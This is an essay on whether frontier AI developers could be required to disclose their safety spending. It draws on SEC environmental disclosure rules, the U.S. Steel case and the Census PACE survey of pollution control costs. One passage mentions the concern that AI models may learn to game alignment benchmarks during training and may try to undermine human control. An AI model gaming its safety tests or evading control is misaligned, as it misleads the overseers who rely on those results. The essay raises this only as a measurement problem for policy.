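# Mandated disclosure of safety and compliance spending: precedents from other industries and their use for AI

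## What a spending disclosure mandate is, and why AI safety raises the question

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to report specified information to the public, investors or a regulator. A spending disclosure mandate requires a firm to report how much money, or another resource such as staff or computing time, it devotes to controlling a risk that its business creates. Governments have placed such duties, or similar ones, on companies that pollute, dig mines, run nuclear power stations or hold valuable data. The question of whether to require such disclosure has come up again with frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of them warn that such models could do serious harm, but they publish very little about what they spend on preventing it.

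The columnist Parmy Olson asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI for figures on their safety staff, but they declined to give any. Her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Mint, 2026), instead used an estimate from Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety out of more than 11,000 employees, or roughly 3 percent. Three of the four companies said this was too low but did not provide another figure.

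The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, got little further by asking directly. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), it asked each company roughly how many technical staff were on its safety teams. The Chinese developer Z.ai answered "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Another analysis, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), measured the safety share of the companies' published research, but its author concedes that this share has a dubious link to what one actually wants to know.

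A mandatory spending figure would appeal to reformers because it is a single number that readers can compare with last year's or a competitor's, and that a legislature can later turn into a minimum. Some proposals already call for minimums. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants minimum shares of computing power for safety research. A short forum post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), bases its 25 percent figure on the share of capital costs that, by the post's own figures, nuclear plants spend on safety.

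But safety spending is an imperfect measure of safety, since a firm can spend a lot badly, or spend little because its product needs little. Even when the money is well spent, safety's share of the total doesn't show which other uses were cut to fund it. In Gan's economic model, safety's share rises equally whether the extra computing comes from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

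### The parts of a mandate

Suppose a glassworks fits a filter to its chimney, and a legislature wants firms like it to report what they spend on clean air. The law's drafters must make seven decisions, and a poor choice on any of them can make the reported figure nearly useless.

1. Who must report. The law could cover every factory, factories above a certain size, or only companies whose shares the public can buy. For AI, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, discuss thresholds based on the computation that goes into a model or on its number of users. They call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise policymakers to keep the power to replace the metric as well as to update the number.
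2. What triggers the duty. It may be the calendar (a report every year), an event (a chimney fire), or the firm's own judgement that the matter is important enough to mention. That judgement leaves a lot in the firm's hands.
3. What counts. The filter does, surely, and probably the technician who cleans it. The lawyer who argues with the inspector is a harder case, and so is the fine if the lawyer loses.
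4. Against what total. Two million dollars is a lot for a firm that invested $20 million that year and very little for one that invested $2 billion. Dividing qualifying spending by a stated total gives a spending ratio, and the choice of total can matter as much as the choice of what to count.
5. Who checks the figure. The candidates are the firm's auditor, a regulator, an outside specialist, or nobody.
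6. Who sees it. A report to a regulator in confidence can hold details that a firm would fight to keep from its competitors, but neighbours, journalists and shareholders learn nothing from it directly.
7. What follows from a bad figure. "Bad" has two meanings here. A law can punish a false figure severely and attach no consequence at all to a low one, leaving investors, customers or voters to react if they care to.

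### One filter, several figures

Say the filter costs $2 million and should last ten years. That is capital expenditure, which is money spent on an asset that lasts beyond the year. The electricity to run it, the replacement cartridges and half a technician's salary cost $150,000 a year. These are operating expenditure, the running costs that the firm charges to the year in which they arise. If the glassworks invested $20 million in total, the filter made up 10 percent of its capital expenditure. The following year it buys no filter, so the ratio drops to zero even though the air is just as clean.

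The firm's accounts give yet another figure, because accountants spread the price of an asset over its life. With $200,000 a year of depreciation plus the running costs, the filter costs $350,000 in each of the ten years. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things, so a mandate that only requires firms to report what they spend lets each firm choose the figure it prefers.

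The distinction between capital and operating expenditure is awkward for AI because the same computing can count as either. It is capital expenditure for a developer that builds a data centre and operating expenditure for one that rents from a cloud provider. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 for a public share offering, Anthropic expects computing and infrastructure to remain its largest operating expense, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* (2026). A mandate that counted only capital expenditure would miss the rented computing that such a company uses for safety research.

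Joint costs, which serve both safety and production, are even harder to count, because any split between the two needs a rule. Suppose the glassworks skips the filter and buys a new furnace for $10 million, which makes more glass and also less soot. Someone could defend any of three rules for counting the clean-air spending. The first would count the full $10 million. The second would count nothing, since the firm wanted a furnace anyway. The third would count only the excess over the cheapest furnace with the same output, which is $2 million if that furnace costs $8 million.

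Anthropic's reply to Olson amounts to a claim that many of its safety costs are joint. The company said that safety was embedded across its key teams, "not siloed into one function", and that Glass.ai's count of 119 safety staff at the company was materially too low. The claim suits Anthropic, but it is plausible, because work that stops a model from following malicious instructions makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell. A rule that counted only dedicated safety teams would penalise a company that had spread safety work across its teams, but counting everyone whose job touches on safety would let a company report almost its whole staff.

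Assurance, a check of the reported figures by an auditor or other independent party, helps with some of this. An auditor can match the $2 million filter to an invoice and a bank payment. Nobody bought the $8 million furnace, so the auditor can confirm that the firm followed the rule, but the comparison still rests on an engineer's estimate. A check on the spending also doesn't show whether the filter works, unless the mandate covers that too. Without assurance, readers are in the same position as the Future of Life Institute when it grades AI companies. The Institute cannot independently verify the companies' individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it lists as a significant limitation of its grades.

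The price of the filter and the technician's hours are input measures, meaning what a firm spends or assigns. Conduct measures cover what the firm does or what inspectors cite it for, such as the hours the filter ran, the tests the firm skipped, and the violations on its record. Outcome measures cover the harm that results, such as illness in the town downwind. A firm can do well on one measure and badly on another. The glassworks might buy an excellent filter but switch it off at night to save electricity, which would give it a good input figure and a bad conduct record. Or it might run the filter consistently and still make people ill because it bought the wrong kind.

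Reporting only outcomes is at least feasible for a chimney, though tracing an illness to one chimney is hard. For frontier AI, nobody can wait for the worst harms that researchers worry about to happen and then count them. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on alignment benchmarks (standard tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), but she says outsiders can hardly tell whether the models simply learned to game the tests during training. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on "demonstrated safety outcomes" using benchmarks and documented incidents, but it admits that this probably understates the true scope of harm. A spending figure looks solid by comparison, which probably explains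 a good part of its appeal.

### How US securities disclosure works

Many of the precedents come from US securities law, which uses the term "registrant" for a company that must file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates securities markets. Companies mostly become registrants by selling securities to the public or listing them on an exchange. Google's parent Alphabet and Meta have been registrants for years. Anthropic and OpenAI have been private companies but may soon go public. Outlook India reports that Anthropic has publicly filed a registration statement for a Nasdaq listing and that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026. Anthropic's statement had not taken effect when that report appeared.

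A registrant's main document is the annual report on Form 10-K, which describes the business and its risks, gives management's account of the year, and contains the audited financial statements. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Streamline Proxy Solicitation Requirements* (2026) explains that the 10-K is legally distinct from the annual report that companies send to shareholders before director elections, although many companies use the 10-K for both. Between annual reports, a company must file a current report on Form 8-K after certain events, such as the departure of a top executive, usually within four business days.

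Two sets of rules govern what goes into these filings. Regulation S-X covers the form and content of the financial statements. Regulation S-K covers the descriptive parts and has been the SEC's central collection of requirements outside the financial statements since 1982, according to *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). Which regulation applies to a safety spending figure affects how much a reader can trust it, because the auditor's opinion covers the financial statements and their notes. A figure in the notes would be audited, while the same figure in the descriptive part would not, unless the rule separately required assurance.

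### The materiality test

Much of this system depends on materiality. A fact counts as material when a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to think it important. The U.S. Supreme Court set this test in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a corporate takeover.

In 1969 National Industries bought 34 percent of TSC from its founder and his family. National then put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board, and the board approved a sale of all TSC's assets to National. The two companies issued a joint proxy statement, the document management uses to ask shareholders for their votes. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that an investment bank had valued the warrants in the deal (rights to buy National shares later at a fixed price) at about $3.50 when they were trading at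 $5.25.

The court of appeals sided with Northway, holding that material facts include everything a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought that standard was too low. It warned that managers who feared liability for trivial omissions might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder *would* consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. A plaintiff does not have to prove that the fact would have changed the vote, only that a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

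The Court then declined to rule that the omissions met the test as a matter of law. The appeals court had calculated that the lower value for the warrants cut the premium on TSC's common stock from 22 percent to 2 percent, but the Court left even this question for trial. Materiality depends on context, and no set percentage makes a fact material. The case concerned a vote, but the SEC applies the same idea to decisions to buy and sell.

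Some disclosure requirements apply regardless of materiality. Current executive pay rules, for example, require companies to report an executive's perquisites once they total $10,000, whether or not they matter to investors. In November 2026 the SEC proposed raising that threshold to $150,000 as part of Atkins's effort to build a regime "rooted in materiality", according to the press release *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (Newsfile, 2026). The agency estimates that its changes to this area of disclosure would save the average registrant about $244,000 a year, as the law firm Akin reports in *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). A new requirement to report safety spending regardless of materiality would go against Atkins's effort.

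The test covers only what matters to investors. If the glassworks belongs to a company with $10 billion in sales, its $2 million filter may not matter to shareholders, even if it matters a great deal to the people who live next to the chimney.

A rough calculation suggests that safety staff at an AI company could be in the same position. Suppose each of the 119 safety employees Glass.ai found at Anthropic costs $1 million a year. They would cost about $60 million for half a year, under 0.4 percent of the roughly $16.3 billion in revenue that Outlook India gives for the first half of 2026. The true figure could be far higher, since Anthropic disputes the headcount and the estimate excludes computing. Size alone also does not determine materiality. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused company, and its prospectus warns that capabilities could advance faster than its safety measures,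 so its investors might well consider even a small figure important. Under a rule that depended on materiality, Anthropic would initially make that judgement itself.

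## Environmental capital spending: reporting only what is material

Industrial companies in the United States have made this kind of judgement about pollution control since the early 1970s. An SEC rule requires registrants to disclose what they expect to spend on pollution control equipment, but only when the amount is material. The rule came out of an eight-year dispute between the agency and environmental groups. During the dispute, SEC staff proposed that every registrant report its environmental spending over a ten-year span, however small the sums, which is much closer to what reformers now want from AI companies. The SEC's commissioners rejected the proposal.

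### The petition and the 1973 rule

On 7 June 1971 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, and the Project on Corporate Responsibility asked the SEC to write new disclosure rules. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which directs federal agencies to consider the environment in their decisions. Both groups campaigned among shareholders for better corporate behaviour. According to the appeal judge McGowan (1979), in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, they complained that managements spent heavily on winning over shareholders, while campaigners found it expensive, and often impossible, to gather the facts for a reply.

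The petitioners wanted facts about each major activity or product of each registrant. *Environmental Disclosure Rules* (1979), in the legal journal *Environmental Law Reporter*, lists six items, including the amount of pollution, the feasibility and cost of reducing it, and the lawsuits it had provoked. The fourth item was "existing and projected expenditures" for reducing pollution. The request included spending from the start, but the petitioners mainly wanted to know about the harm.

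The SEC responded in July 1971 with a release limited to financial matters. Registrants had to disclose when environmental law might require significant capital outlays, materially affect their earning power or materially change their business. In April 1973 the agency replaced the release with formal rules, which required registrants to include in their business descriptions the material effects that complying with environmental law might have on their capital expenditures, earnings and competitive position.

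The 1973 release took a different approach to legal proceedings. A registrant had to describe a private environmental lawsuit if the damages claimed exceeded 10 percent of its current assets (cash, and whatever else it expects to turn into cash within a year). But the SEC deemed every environmental proceeding brought by a government authority material, whatever the sum. So the agency was willing to drop the size test where it thought the existence of a proceeding was worth knowing about, but it made no such exception for spending.

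The petitioners had sued in March 1973, and in December 1974 Judge Charles Richey of the federal district court in Washington ruled for them on procedure. He found that the SEC had not given the public adequate notice that it meant the new rules to satisfy the 1969 Act. He left the rules in force but told the agency to start again and to settle two questions of fact: how much "ethical investors" wanted this information, and what they could do with it to change corporate practices.

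The SEC held 19 days of hearings in April and May 1975 and collected 54 oral presentations and 353 written comments, a record of more than 10,000 pages. A vice president of the Ford Foundation, which managed about $2 billion in assets, said its analysts had to do a lot of research on their own and would welcome help. Hundreds of corporations replied that the information would cost too much to collect and that shareholders weren't seriously interested in it. The National Association of Manufacturers put the minimum cost at more than $1 billion for 2,000 large plants, or about $500,000 each. It reached this figure by scaling up the cost of an environmental impact study at one plant. Such a study involves much more work than a table of expenditures, which a company could compile largely from its own accounts.

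### What the staff proposed

On 9 September 1975 the staff of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance sent the commissioners a memorandum, the SEC's *Disclosure recommendations regarding environmental equal employment and other socially significant matters* (1975). It recommended that every registrant report:

- its capital expenditure on environmental control facilities in each of the last five fiscal years;
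- its operating costs for environmental protection in each of the same five years;
- its estimated capital expenditure on such facilities in each of the next five years, if it had reason to know that it would have to spend the money;
- management's current plan for financing those future expenditures.

The condition on forecasts was less of a loophole than it sounds. The staff gave the example of a company with a variance, which is temporary official permission to miss a standard. Such a company knows it must buy the equipment to meet the standard by a certain date, so it should be able to estimate the cost.

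The proposal had no materiality test because the staff thought the full figures would help investors "discern a company's actual policy" on the environment. Each registrant would also have had to print a general statement of its environmental policy immediately after the figures, including any changes it had made to its products or production methods. Readers could then have compared the company's stated policy with its spending.

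When an expenditure served partly to replace or add equipment and partly to comply with environmental rules, management was told only to allocate the cost of compliance "on a reasonable basis". The glassworks could therefore have counted $2 million of its new furnace as clean-air spending, or much more. The staff did not ask companies to disclose their allocation method or to obtain assurance on the figures. The figures would have gone into the description of the business, which the auditor's opinion does not cover.

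The proposed table of expenditures was fairly moderate by the standards of the dispute, and the staff recommended it after trying to keep the burden down. They advised against the petitioners' full list because they expected it to produce a mass of disclosure that most investors would not find meaningful and that might obscure more important facts. They also advised the commissioners to keep the materiality test for equal employment and other social matters.

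### Why the Commission refused

The commissioners announced their conclusions on 14 October 1975. They considered five options: full disclosure of environmental effects, disclosure of violations, disclosure of all environmental litigation, statements of environmental policy, and disclosure of all capital expenditures and expenses for environmental purposes. They rejected all but the disclosure of violations, and in May 1976 they dropped that too, largely because the compliance reports that companies would have had to list didn't separate trivial violations from serious ones.

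The SEC's commissioners rejected the spending option because they thought the figures would not generally be a "meaningful index of corporate environmental practices", according to the second district court ruling in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Richey, 1977). The amounts depend partly on how much a company's business affects the environment and whether the law had already required it to install controls.

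The commissioners had a point. A steelmaker will spend more on pollution control than an insurance company, regardless of which is more conscientious. Among steelmakers, one that bought its equipment in 1970 will spend less in 1975 than a rival that put off the purchase until then.

Even so, this objection applies much more strongly to a single year's figure than to the staff's proposal. Five years of history would have shown the equipment bought in 1970, and comparing steelmakers only with other steelmakers would have dealt with much of the remaining problem. Richey wrote that he could not understand, without a fuller explanation, why dependence on several factors should make the figures meaningless. Profits also depend on several factors, and registrants still report them.

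The commissioners also had broader reasons that applied to all five options. They read the securities laws as aimed mainly at economically significant information, and they held that the SEC could not require disclosure solely to change how companies behave. Many critics have disputed that view of the purpose of securities disclosure. The commissioners also worried about cost, and about filings so long and detailed that investors would miss what mattered. These concerns apply much more strongly to the petitioners' request for a full account of each product's pollution than to a short table of spending figures.

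In May 1976 the SEC adopted a small part of the staff's plan for disclosing spending. Registrants had to disclose their material estimated capital expenditures for pollution control facilities in the current year, the next year, and any later years for which the amount was material. The rule left out two large parts of the plan: operating costs, except where compliance had a material effect on earnings, and past spending. Without past spending, a reader could not routinely check last year's forecast against what the company went on to do. When the SEC published the proposed rules, Environmental Law Reporter's *SEC's New Corporate Environmental Disclosure Rules Hinge on Overly Narrow Reading* criticized them for adding little to those of 1973.

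### The courts and the missing champion

The petitioners went back to Richey, who ruled for them again on 19 May 1977. He agreed with the SEC that the 1969 Act did not oblige it to adopt any particular disclosure rule. But he found its refusal "arbitrary and capricious", the standard American courts use to overturn an agency's decision as irrational. The SEC had called the costs excessive without findings to support this. It had also assumed that environmental disclosure would have to appear in every type of filing, and had never considered sending it only to existing shareholders before they voted. The SEC itself had said that shareholders were more likely to use such information for voting than for trading.

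The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him on 20 April 1979. McGowan, who wrote the opinion, held that Congress had given the SEC broad discretion over disclosure and that judges should be slow to second-guess a decision *not* to make a rule. He did not think the agency needed hard evidence on costs and benefits, since very little existed even for the financial disclosures it had required for decades. He found that virtually no commenter had made a credible attempt to quantify either the costs or the benefits.

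McGowan's opinion also suggests why the spending option got so little attention. The staff's summary of the record suggested widespread support for it among commenters, but he found that it had never had much organised or documented support. The petitioners were asking for something larger, so they did not treat it as significant, and the corporations wanted no new rule. The Federal Power Commission already required the electric utilities it regulated to report their environmental protection facilities and expenses, but nobody seems to have developed this example for the record.

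The court allowed the SEC to refuse to require a spending table, but it did not say that the SEC lacked the power to require one.

### U.S. Steel

Five months later, on 27 September 1979, the SEC applied its narrower rule in an order against United States Steel Corporation. It found that the company's reports for 1973 to 1977 had failed to comply with the environmental disclosure rules. The company consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

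The company's officers and directors had known about its environmental problems and their possible consequences as early as 1971. Over the following years, the company several times estimated what environmental regulation would cost it. According to the SEC, it also had an active policy of resisting requirements it considered unreasonable, and of minimising and delaying capital spending on controls, even though this exposed it to substantial civil and criminal penalties.

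U.S. Steel told shareholders only part of this. It reported some figures on the cost of compliance and disclosed pending court cases, but left out material capital expenditures that lay further ahead. It also often left out administrative proceedings, whether the government or the company had begun them, and did not fully describe its approach to compliance or the risk this carried. As a result, the pollution control costs it was putting off were much harder for shareholders to see than the spending it reported.

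Under the settlement, U.S. Steel agreed to appoint an independent consultant to estimate the potential cost of bringing its facilities into compliance (SEC, 1979). According to Environmental Law Reporter, the estimate had to include penalties for noncompliance, and the study had to go to both the SEC and the company's board. U.S. Steel also had to set up a task force to review its environmental disclosure and recommend better procedures to the board's audit committee. It had to file the order with its reports and tell shareholders and prospective investors about it.

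The study called for a more useful figure than the 1976 rule did. The rule required a company to report what it planned to spend, so a company that planned to do very little had very little to report. For the study, the consultant had to estimate what U.S. Steel would *need* to spend to meet the law. An investor, or someone living near the mill, would most want to know the difference between the two figures.

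On the day of the order, the SEC also published a release that applied its reasoning to all registrants. A company that expects material capital expenditures beyond those it has already authorised and disclosed must say so. If it reasonably expects costs in some future year to be materially higher than in the next two, it may have to develop an estimate and publish it. The SEC declined to require every company to state its environmental policy, but a company that chooses to publish one must make it accurate and complete enough not to mislead. Environmental Law Reporter expected this rule to make companies wary of statements meant to improve their image, since any claim to comply with the law might oblige them to describe times they had resisted it.

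The journal's description of the new policy as a significant step towards what the environmental groups had wanted seems too generous to the rule itself. The SEC said this was its first enforcement action under its environmental disclosure rules, and it came more than six years after the 1973 release. The reports it found deficient covered five years, and the company had known of its problems for longer. The case shows that a very large company could leave out such costs for years under a materiality rule, and that to establish the omission the SEC had to examine what the company's managers knew as well as what they had filed. One case can't show how many other registrants left out similar costs.

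### The rule today

The duty later became part of Item 101 of Regulation S-K and kept its 1976 form for decades. The Environmental Law Reporter (1995) described a requirement to disclose material estimated capital expenditures for pollution control in the current and succeeding fiscal years and in future periods.

Since the SEC rewrote the item in 2020, Item 101(c)(2)(i) has required a registrant to describe the material effects that complying with government regulations, including environmental regulations, may have on its capital expenditures, earnings and competitive position. The description must include estimated capital expenditures for environmental control facilities for the current fiscal year and any other material subsequent period. A registrant must disclose this information only to the extent that it is material to understanding the business as a whole.

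The amendments extended the general duty from environmental law to all government regulation. They also removed the express requirement to include an estimate for the next fiscal year. A company now includes that estimate only if it considers the period material.

| | Staff proposal, 1975 | SEC rule, 1976 | Item 101(c)(2)(i), since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past spending | Capital and operating costs for five years | No separate figures | No separate figures |
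| Future spending | Capital costs for five years, with a financing plan | Capital costs for this year, next year and later material years | Capital costs for this year and later material periods |
| Materiality test | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joint costs | Management splits them "on a reasonable basis" | No stated rule | No stated rule |

### A large company and a small budget

Under the 2020 wording, a frontier developer that is a registrant already has to describe the material effects of complying with AI regulations, just as a steelmaker does with pollution law. But the item covers compliance costs, which do not include voluntary safety research. Where the law requires little, a developer would have little to report under this item, however much it spent on safety.

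Suppose a legislature required AI registrants to disclose all their safety spending, but kept the rule that only material amounts must be reported. Two developers each spend $300 million a year on safety. If the smaller one spends $3 billion in total, safety is 10 percent of its spending, and it would have a hard time calling the amount immaterial. If the larger one spends $60 billion in total, safety is only half a percent, and it could plausibly argue that the amount is immaterial and leave it out. If it did, the public would learn only the smaller developer's safety spending, even though the larger one probably has the more capable models.

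The same thing can happen to one company over time. A developer could double its safety budget in a year when its other spending grew tenfold, and the safety figure could drop out of its annual report. A reader who noticed the omission would not know whether the company had cut the budget, had judged it too small to mention, or had never added it up.

Materiality depends on more than size, so a developer that advertises its caution might have to report even a small safety budget. The U.S. Steel release supports this argument somewhat, since a company that publishes a policy must disclose enough to keep the policy from being misleading. But the company first decides for itself what is material, and the SEC found that U.S. Steel's managers got this wrong for five consecutive years.

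A drafter who wants the figure from every large developer therefore has to require it regardless of materiality, as the SEC's staff proposed in 1975. The SEC had already done this for legal proceedings in a 1973 release, which required registrants to report every environmental proceeding that a government brought against them, regardless of the company's size.

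## Separating pollution control costs from production costs

In 1975 the SEC's staff would have let every company split its joint costs "on a reasonable basis". The U.S. Census Bureau instead gave factories a written rule for separating pollution control costs from production costs in its Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) survey. It had been collecting pollution control figures from thousands of factories since 1973 and adding them up, and the total means little if each factory splits its costs differently. Economists have since tested the survey's figures, and they disagree even about whether they are too high or too low.

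### Who answered, and who saw the answers

The Bureau ran PACE every year from 1973 to 1994, except 1987, and then only twice more, for 1999 and 2005. It sampled individual plants rather than companies, mailing the form to 17,800 plants in 1994 and about 20,000 in 2005. Larger plants were more likely to be selected. In most years the Bureau skipped plants with fewer than 20 employees, because they had accounted for only about 2 percent of pollution control costs in early surveys (Streitwieser, *Evaluation and Use of the Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures Survey*, 1995).

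Each plant reported its capital expenditure and operating costs for pollution control, and divided both among air, water and solid waste. The law required plants to reply, which the Bureau estimated took an average of eight hours in 2005. In return, according to the *2005 Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures (PACE) Survey Guidelines* (2006), only people sworn to secrecy could see a plant's answers, and they could use them only for statistics. Even the copy in the plant's own files was immune from legal process. The Bureau published totals by industry and state, and withheld any figure that would have revealed an individual company's data.

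Because PACE responses were confidential, the public could not use the survey to learn which of two steelmakers spent more on clean air. PACE is useful as a precedent because of its definitions and what happened when thousands of plants tried to apply them. Confidentiality also gave plants little reason to distort their answers, although Streitwieser reports that many respondents believed the data went to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal pollution regulator.

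The Census Bureau stopped the survey after 1994 to save money. The Bureau of Economic Analysis also ended its yearly estimates of national pollution control spending with the 1994 figure, which was $122 billion according to the Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Protection* (1997). The EPA then paid for a survey of 1999 spending, which the Census Bureau planned to repeat every two to five years. Only the 2005 survey followed, because of limited resources and the cost to both agencies, according to the EPA's web page *Pollution Abatement Costs and Expenditures*.

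The Census Bureau estimated that manufacturers' pollution control spending in 2005 included $5.9 billion in capital expenditure, or 4.6 percent of all their capital expenditure, and $20.7 billion in operating costs, or about 0.4 percent of the value of the goods they shipped. About $3.1 billion of the capital expenditure was for treating or capturing pollution after it had formed. Another $2.1 billion was for prevention, which means changing the production process so that less pollution forms. The estimates are based on replies from roughly 75 percent of the survey sample.

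### What would the plant have bought instead?

Equipment at the end of a process is easy to count. A scrubber that cleans the smoke in a chimney has one purpose, so the plant reports its whole price. In 1994, such equipment accounted for 52 percent of pollution control investment for air, 70 percent for water and 62 percent for solid waste, according to *A Change of PACE* (Becker and Shadbegian, 2004). The rest went into redesigned processes, where the same machine makes the product and avoids the pollution.

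From the survey's earliest days, the Bureau told plants to estimate the difference between what they spent on those machines and what they would have spent on equipment without the pollution control features.

The 2005 guidelines include an example in which a plant spends $8 million on equipment for the exhaust of an industrial dryer. The plant would need $1.8 million of this equipment, a device that separates the dried material from the air, even without environmental law. It therefore reports only the other $6.2 million, which it spent on a stack and a precipitator that removes dust. The same rule applies to operating costs. A plant that pays $30 a ton for low-sulphur coal when dirtier coal costs $20 reports only the extra $10 a ton.

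Both cases are easy because the alternative has a known price. Suppose a plant buys a low-emission boiler for $10 million when a plain one would have cost $8 million. The plant reports the $2 million difference, as with the glassworks' furnace. But buying a plain boiler is only one of the things the plant might have done instead.

| Without the environmental aim, the plant would have... | Cost of that alternative | Pollution control spending |
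|---|---|---|
| bought a plain boiler | $8 million | $2 million |
| bought the cheapest boiler the law allows | $9.6 million | $0.4 million |
| bought the same boiler, because every maker now builds in clean burners | $10 million | Nothing |
| repaired its old boiler | $1 million | $9 million |

The plant pays the same $10 million in every row. The first baseline captures the cost of all environmental measures, whether required by law or voluntary. PACE was meant to measure roughly this, since it covered both. The second baseline captures only the cost of what the plant did beyond its legal duty, and would suit a reader who wants to know how conscientious the company is.

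The third row is awkward because once clean burners are standard, nobody sells the plain boiler any more and the reported cost drops to zero. In the fourth row, the plant replaces a boiler that could have run for years. Reporting $9 million probably overstates the cost of pollution control, because the plant also gets a newer boiler, but reporting only the $2 million price of the cleaner features would leave out the cost of replacing the old boiler early.

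Becker and Shadbegian presume that the estimate became harder for plants to make as equipment without clean features became rarer. In 1992 the Bureau added a fallback for plants that could not estimate the cost. If the main purpose of a project was environmental protection, the plant reported the whole cost. Otherwise it reported nothing, even if the project included features that the law required. Under this rule, a plant would report either $10 million or zero for the boiler. The fallback is easy to apply, but it depends on the company's motive for the project, which is much harder for outsiders to check than prices.

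For 2005, the EPA and the Bureau kept both ideas, requiring plants to report only the extra cost of pollution control, and only where pollution control was the primary purpose. But plants also had to report any part of a project they could specifically identify as pollution control, which seems to conflict with the primary-purpose condition. They had to leave out cleaner raw materials that were cheaper than the old ones, so those savings never offset the extra cost of other switches.

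### How new definitions broke the series

In 1999 the questionnaire redefined pollution abatement as the treatment of pollution after it forms, and made prevention, recycling and disposal separate items. Plants reported capital and operating spending on prevention as a single sum, so the two could not be separated. The new definition of operating costs also left out depreciation, which had come to almost $3 billion in 1994, or more than 15 percent of the total. "Pollution abatement operating costs" therefore covered much less in 1999 than in 1994. Becker and Shadbegian warn that readers of the 1999 publication might not notice the change.

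Becker and Shadbegian had access to the confidential answers, so they could make the figures for the two years roughly comparable. They found that spending fell 27 percent, from $17.92 to $13.07 per $1,000 of value added (what a plant adds to the value of the materials it buys). Petroleum refineries reported 60 percent less, while steel mills reported 11 percent more.

They could not rule out a real decline, but thought it much more likely that the 1999 survey's figures were too low. The Bureau mailed the forms in September 2000, so plants had to recall spending from up to 20 months earlier. Each spending question had a box for "information not available", which may have tempted some plants to skip the estimate. The Bureau's staff corrected implausibly high answers but did not look for implausibly low ones.

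Even the order of the questions may have affected reported spending. After a question about pollutants that affect several media at once, such as air and water, moved from the last page of the form to the second, reported spending on them as a share of value added rose by 327 percent.

The EPA began redeveloping the PACE survey in late 2003, according to Becker and Shadbegian's *Issues and Challenges in Measuring Environmental Expenditures by U.S. Manufacturing* (2007). Its contractor tested a new form at 18 facilities and compared their answers with independent cost estimates. The Census Bureau then ran a pilot with 2,000 more facilities. The EPA describes this as the first extensive evaluation of the survey, which had been running for more than 20 years.

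The 2005 form returned to something close to the 1994 definition, with prevention and depreciation back in the totals. It also asked plants to include employee benefits in labour costs for the first time. The EPA considers most direct comparisons with 1999 essentially meaningless, but it does compare 2005 with 1994, and finds that capital expenditure on pollution control fell from $10.0 billion to $5.9 billion in 2005 dollars. The totals alone don't show why reported spending fell. Factories may already have bought most of what they needed, or clean features may have become standard and dropped out of the count, as with the boiler in the third row.

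### What plants wrote on the form

Streitwieser, an economist at the Census Bureau's research centre, matched PACE answers from 1979 to 1993 with what the same plants told the Bureau about their overall business. She left out 1983, because much of the surviving data did not come from actual responses, and 1987, because there was no survey that year.

Of the plants that reported investing in pollution control, about 6 percent reported more investment in it than their total investment. Some had left pollution control out of the total. Others had put all their environmental spending on the PACE form, including what they spent for production reasons. Reporting of depreciation was worse. In the mid-1980s, about 10 percent of plants with such costs gave impossible figures. Only a few plants did so for labour and materials. Streitwieser concludes that plants find it far harder to measure capital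 spending, and to work out the share that goes to pollution control, than to do the same for labour and materials.

She recommended that the Bureau routinely compare each plant's pollution control investment with its total investment and query any plant where the first was larger. That check easily catches impossible ratios, but it would miss a plant that reported $4 million for the boiler's clean features when the correct figure was $2 million.

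From 1988 to 1992, plants also left an average of 57 percent of the items on the form blank. The Bureau treated blanks as zeros, without knowing for certain whether a plant had spent nothing or had not answered. In 1989 it filled in 17 percent of the items itself, generally by adjusting the plant's figure from the previous year by the average change in its industry. Survey staff told Streitwieser that large companies in heavily polluting industries kept the best records, so the figures are probably most reliable for the companies that account for most of the spending.

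### Hidden costs and overstated costs

A plant can follow the instructions exactly and still report a figure far from its actual pollution control costs. If production workers spend an hour a day tending a filter but their wages stay in the production budget, the reported figure is too low. It is too high if the new boiler burns less fuel than the plain one would have, because the fuel savings offset part of the $2 million.

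Joshi, Krishnan and Lave (2001), in *Estimating the Hidden Costs of Environmental Regulation*, found large errors of the first kind. They used data from 55 steel mills to estimate how a mill's total costs moved with its "visible" environmental costs, those its accounting system classified correctly, and then interviewed corporate managers and plant accountants. Each extra dollar of visible cost was associated with a $10 to $11 increase in total cost, so $9 to $10 was hidden in other accounts.

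This estimate applies to an extra dollar, so multiplying an industry's total pollution control costs by ten would be a mistake. For example, makers of steel and other primary metals reported $2.3 billion in pollution control operating costs for 2005. Ten times that would be about 11 percent of the value of their shipments.

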